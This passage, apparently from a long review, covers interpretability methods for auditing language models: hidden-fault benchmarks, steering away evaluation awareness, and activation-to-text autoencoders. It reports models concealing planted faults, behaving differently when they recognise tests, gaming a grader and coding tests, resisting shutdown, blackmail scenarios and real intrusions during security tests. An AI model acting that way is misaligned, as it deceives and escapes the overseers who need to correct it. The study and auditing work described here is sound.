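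White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder concealment training. On these models, the average success rate was 46.9 per cent with a white-box tool and 40.2 per cent with chat alone, but the improved text completion reached 86.6 per cent. On models with the tougher concealment training, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average. A steering vector meant to make models more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

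A sparse autoencoder did make a clear difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But with each of two black-box tools, the agent found the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs.

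The researchers also scored the tools without an investigator. In one of these tests, a language model that already knew the hidden behaviour judged whether a tool's output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on such tests and still failed to help the agent, for three main reasons:

- **Neglect.** The agent never used simple text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.
- **Distraction.** A noisy tool drew the agent away from questions that would have worked.
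- **Missing the point.** One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never checked for this kind of cheating.

The last of these matters most for judging interpretability research. Researchers who already know a model's fault can much more easily see that a feature fits it, so their demonstrations will make a tool look more useful than it is. Better agents may narrow the gap. On the hardest models, though, which were trained on conversations and given the tougher concealment training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

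### Known concepts and unfamiliar inputs

When an auditor already knows what to look for, such as deception or a request for help with a weapon, the baseline is a plain linear probe. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected a probe built on a few sparse-autoencoder features to work better than this baseline on new kinds of input, because it should be less likely to rely on spurious patterns in the training examples. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team wrote that this prediction "by and large seems to have been false".

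*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led study with Nanda as senior author, tested the idea on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The plain probes used activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model. For the sparse-autoencoder probes, the researchers picked the features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a classifier on those alone. They then tested whether adding these probes to the ordinary methods improved results, choosing the best method for each dataset on one set of examples and scoring it on another. They chose the sparse-autoencoder probes for 14 datasets, and having them available slightly lowered the average score. Adding them also didn't help when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled.

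To test new kinds of input, the researchers used eight datasets and changed the test examples, for instance by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain probes generally did better. In one failure, a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English sentences, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, but only 0.64 on French ones. It wasn't active at all on the French phrase for "living room", so the label was accurate only for the text they had looked at.

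Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak comparison can make a method look good. Their sparse-autoencoder probe, when it used every word of a text, beat plain probes on 19.6 per cent of datasets if the plain probes used only the last word, but on only 8.7 per cent if they also used every word.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether probes could recognise unanswerable questions. On familiar data, the best single features were about 80 per cent accurate and linear probes about 90 per cent. Results on unfamiliar data were mixed, and a few features did as well as the probes.

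Plain probes also have a weakness, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) traces to superposition. An activation can be written as *y* = *Wz*, where *z* lists the strengths of the features. If *W* loses no information, a probe on *y* can detect any property that a weighted sum of *z* can. When there are more features than dimensions, *W* must lose some information, and a probe that works on familiar combinations of concepts can fail on new ones. In the same experiments, sparse coding recovered the underlying features where sparse autoencoders failed. Breaking activations into features may therefore be a sound idea even if sparse autoencoders, the tool most people have used for it, do it poorly.

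Sparse autoencoders are still useful for a narrower purpose, suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, called them "actually pretty great" for this, but said they did worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew the concept. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) makes the same distinction. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences and concluded that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. A plain probe also found these errors, but the researchers had only looked for them because of the feature. However, the agents in AuditBench also had to find unknown faults, and sparse autoencoders gave them little benefit on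 any type of model.

### How planted faults differ from real ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. Researchers usually add it in a short burst of training on a single theme, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes only a small and readable part of what a model represents. A fault that developed gradually over the whole of training might be spread more widely. But real faults could also be easier to find, since most haven't been through special training to resist questioning. Nobody knows which of the 56 models is most like a future model with a real hidden aim, and success rates differ so much between types of model that how good a tool looks depends largely on which type it is tested on.

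The investigators also know that the model has a fault, so they can keep looking until they find it. AuditBench did not penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. An auditor deciding whether to release a model must be able to conclude that nothing is wrong, and needs to know how often a tool raises a false alarm. Anthropic has run a blind game that is closer to the auditor's situation. A human auditor and an AI agent had to say which of five models were saboteurs, when three were and two were harmless. The game tested only basic cases, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

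Another problem is that a tool may seem useful only in hindsight. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the tools would have won the game, and that ten models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

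A good detection rate would apply only to the kinds of fault that researchers thought to plant. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench are not a random sample of what can go wrong in a model, so an agent that found all 14 every time might still miss most of the problems in a real model.

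## Use on real models, and why two laboratories changed their aims

When investigators audit a real model, nobody has planted a fault, so they can't check their findings against a known answer. Anthropic had no such answer in 2025 when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. One of its tests had 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something unethical, often in its own interest, such as deleting evidence of its misconduct. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80 per cent it said the scenario looked like a test.

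*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with a simplified account of this case. In that account, misbehaviour had dropped to 0 per cent because the model recognised the tests, and Anthropic's researchers brought it back to roughly 8 per cent by subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports more mixed results. The researchers tried 14 vectors, most of which produced rates between 0 and 5 per cent, and the highest rate from any of them was 8 to 9 per cent. Anthropic also attributes only part of the improvement to evaluation awareness.

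### Finding the directions to subtract

The researchers first looked for what had changed during the later stages of training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final version. Features had hardly changed on ordinary documents. On the misbehaviour tests, four of the features that had grown most represented fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. The researchers took the first four vectors from these features and picked six more features less systematically.

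They made the other four vectors from pairs of short prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They ran the model on both, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and took the difference, *v* = *a*(fictional) − *a*(real). Whatever the two prompts share cancels out, so *v* mostly represents the contrast between fiction and reality. During the tests they subtracted a multiple of *v* from the activation at every token, which pushes the model towards treating the scenario as real.

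According to *A Pragmatic Vision*, the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not outperform it despite years of work on them. This is probably because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to remove. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than plain probes in that situation. The comparison wasn't clean, though, because the researchers gave all the feature vectors the same length but let the lengths of the prompt vectors vary. In a second experiment, with longer simulated conversations, one vector of each kind increased several types of bad behaviour. The autoencoder had also shown the growth in these features before anyone specified what to look for.

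### Removed awareness or a damaged model?

A large enough change to a model's activations will damage it, and that damage alone might lead it to delete files. Anthropic therefore discarded garbled answers and repeated the experiment with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. The random features reduced remarks about testing less and produced no misbehaviour. The prompt pairs also do not mention good or bad conduct, so subtracting them is less likely to remove the model's ethics along with its suspicion that it is being tested.

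Steering shows the effect of changing the features, so the researchers also checked whether the features mattered in unsteered answers. They took 1,000 of these from an earlier snapshot of the model, which still sometimes gave misaligned answers. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the four features predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance. This supports the explanation, but the features accounted for only a small part of the variation.

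Some doubt remains. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any written reasoning about the deletion, which was unusual for a misaligned answer. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action or reason less well. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength to get large visible effects, which tends to raise the measured rate of misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision* recommends choosing the strength only by how well it suppresses awareness, not by the rate of misbehaviour. However, steering with random features produced no misbehaviour, which limits how much these problems can explain.

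A better check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers can see whether steering such a model restores the behaviour it was trained to show in real use or produces something new.

The effect also varied widely between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5's responses always mentioned being in a test, and steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, only 10 per cent of its responses mentioned testing, and steering produced no misbehaviour. Steering made an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 behave much worse, sometimes worse than Sonnet 4, so later training seems to have improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. In most of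 the failures, the model went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing an aim of its own.

The 8 per cent figure is good evidence that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the test, which nobody could have established from the score alone. The figure is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid

Sonnet 4.5 usually said when it suspected a test, but a model can also suspect one without saying so. Anthropic's researchers looked for unstated suspicion in their 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate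 me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the text for any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The figure was 26 per cent for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent for real conversations, which suggests that false alarms are rare. The method flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's own staff, but both were about designing evaluations.

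Nobody can observe what the model believes, so these figures can't be checked directly. The researchers instead changed things that ought to affect the belief. They compared tests with real use, steered the model's evaluation awareness, and made test scenarios more realistic, and each time the measured awareness moved in the expected direction. The measure evidently tracks something connected with testing, but these results don't show that 26 per cent is accurate. A model may also recognise a benchmark without behaving differently on it, and on SWE-bench the texts sometimes mentioned little more than the benchmark's name.

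Two other findings from the audit were easier to check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's texts suggested that, well before the model wrote any Russian, it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such data. This is the firmest confirmation in the audit, because the faulty data exists whether or not the autoencoder is reliable. Someone who thought to search for answers in a different language from their prompts might also have found the data.

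The second finding came from a test in which the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The texts referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91", from the model's own calculation, had outweighed one for "ends in 92", from the tool. The graph supports the account of the arithmetic, but it is less direct evidence about whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

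### Explaining real misbehaviour

Intent was also the main question in a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros, which are shorthand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. From the transcript alone, this could have been a careless mistake. The natural language autoencoder described the model as reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it. None of that reasoning appeared in what the model wrote.

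The text these autoencoders produce is sometimes made up, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler example in Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, after telling it in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. With this vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random one. The text had therefore captured something that influenced the model's choice. This makes the account of Mythos Preview more believable but doesn't confirm it.

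Some incidents in 2026 were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Whether a model believed what it had been told therefore matters a great deal, and a transcript may not settle that. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that his interpretability team has put a lot of work into them.

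Investigators found the incidents by reading transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set that contained the fourth. Staff came across that set while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, so Anthropic could not have used one for a search this large. For now, these tools are mostly useful once somebody knows which transcript to examine.

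The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found another incident in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. The same question had arisen in the audit of Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier, and white-box methods had still not produced an answer that both sides accepted.

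None of these cases provides a detection rate, because nobody knows what the audits missed. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the comparison of snapshots found no features for deception or secrecy, and Anthropic warned that the experiments were "far from airtight". Anthropic also built most of the tools, audited its own models and chose which findings to publish. Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. AISI published an independent report alongside Anthropic's, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for a review with METR. But these reviews concern known incidents, and an audit that found nothing is much harder for an outsider to check.

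### DeepMind's change of aims

The Sonnet 4.5 audit impressed Google DeepMind's interpretability team because even a very partial understanding of the model had been useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision*, published in December 2025, the team announced that it had given up its goal of full reverse-engineering in favour of what it called pragmatic interpretability. It was disappointed with the field's progress towards full reverse-engineering, including its own. Reconstruction errors showed no sign of disappearing, and models now did much of their work through long written reasoning and tools, which existing techniques handled badly. Models had also started to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as cheating on tasks or recognising when they were being tested.

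The team also thought it had measured the wrong thing. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how useful an improvement was if the score was still far from perfect. The researchers learnt more from testing the autoencoders on actual tasks, and the poor results led them to cut back their work on the method.

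They now recommend working backwards from a safety goal. For evaluation awareness, the steps are:

1. Start with the eventual goal, which is to judge how well aligned future models are.
2. Choose a narrower goal that would help, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. The team calls this a "North Star".
3. Find a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. Here it is to take a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test, and suppress the recognition.
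4. Try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering and probes. Develop something more complicated only if they fail.

The last step can involve no interpretability. The team had investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation.

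A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that lies without writing this. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy task might differ from the real goal.

The researchers argue that an additional researcher will probably do more good by working on proxy tasks than on full reverse-engineering, and that people should judge full reverse-engineering by its results on such tasks too. They do not say everyone should stop pursuing it. They call it one bet among several and can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment.

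Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this kind of planning steers people away from deep discoveries. The reply was that most progress is incremental. That may be true, but a few deep discoveries could matter more than many small advances, so it doesn't fully answer him. The team's own leading example also partly supports him. By the team's account, the work on Sonnet 4.5 began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research.

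The team still leaves room for curiosity, but suggests limiting free exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks and extended no more than once, then looking for a task that would confirm the insight. It thinks Lindsey's group can work under looser rules because that group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. The advice is sensible for someone choosing a first project, but two weeks would be very short for an idea like the sparse autoencoder.

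### Anthropic's change of aims

Lindsey announced Anthropic's change a year later, in December 2026. Explaining models completely had proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on work that should be useful within 18 months. This mainly means detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues some basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

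The main worry is that reading a model's written reasoning will become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading the reasoning, which explained Gemini's behaviour with so little effort, will work less often, and investigators will need white-box methods more.

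The two laboratories reached similar positions for partly different reasons. Both stopped treating a complete explanation of a model as the way to make interpretability useful, and both now want results on present models. DeepMind's argument was mostly about how to do research. Its team found that it could fool itself without objective tasks, and that simple methods, including black-box ones, often worked. Anthropic's argument is more about urgency, because its models had caused real incidents and it expects black-box methods to get worse. DeepMind was also willing to wait longer. It wanted work to be useful within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five.

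Much now depends on monitors that read activations while a model is in use. Translating activations into text has gone better than explaining them completely, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on such tools. In May it still considered natural language autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can catch some things that other checks miss, as Nanda had argued they might, but Anthropic will presumably still have to rely mainly on the black-box methods it expects to weaken. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's update, warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.
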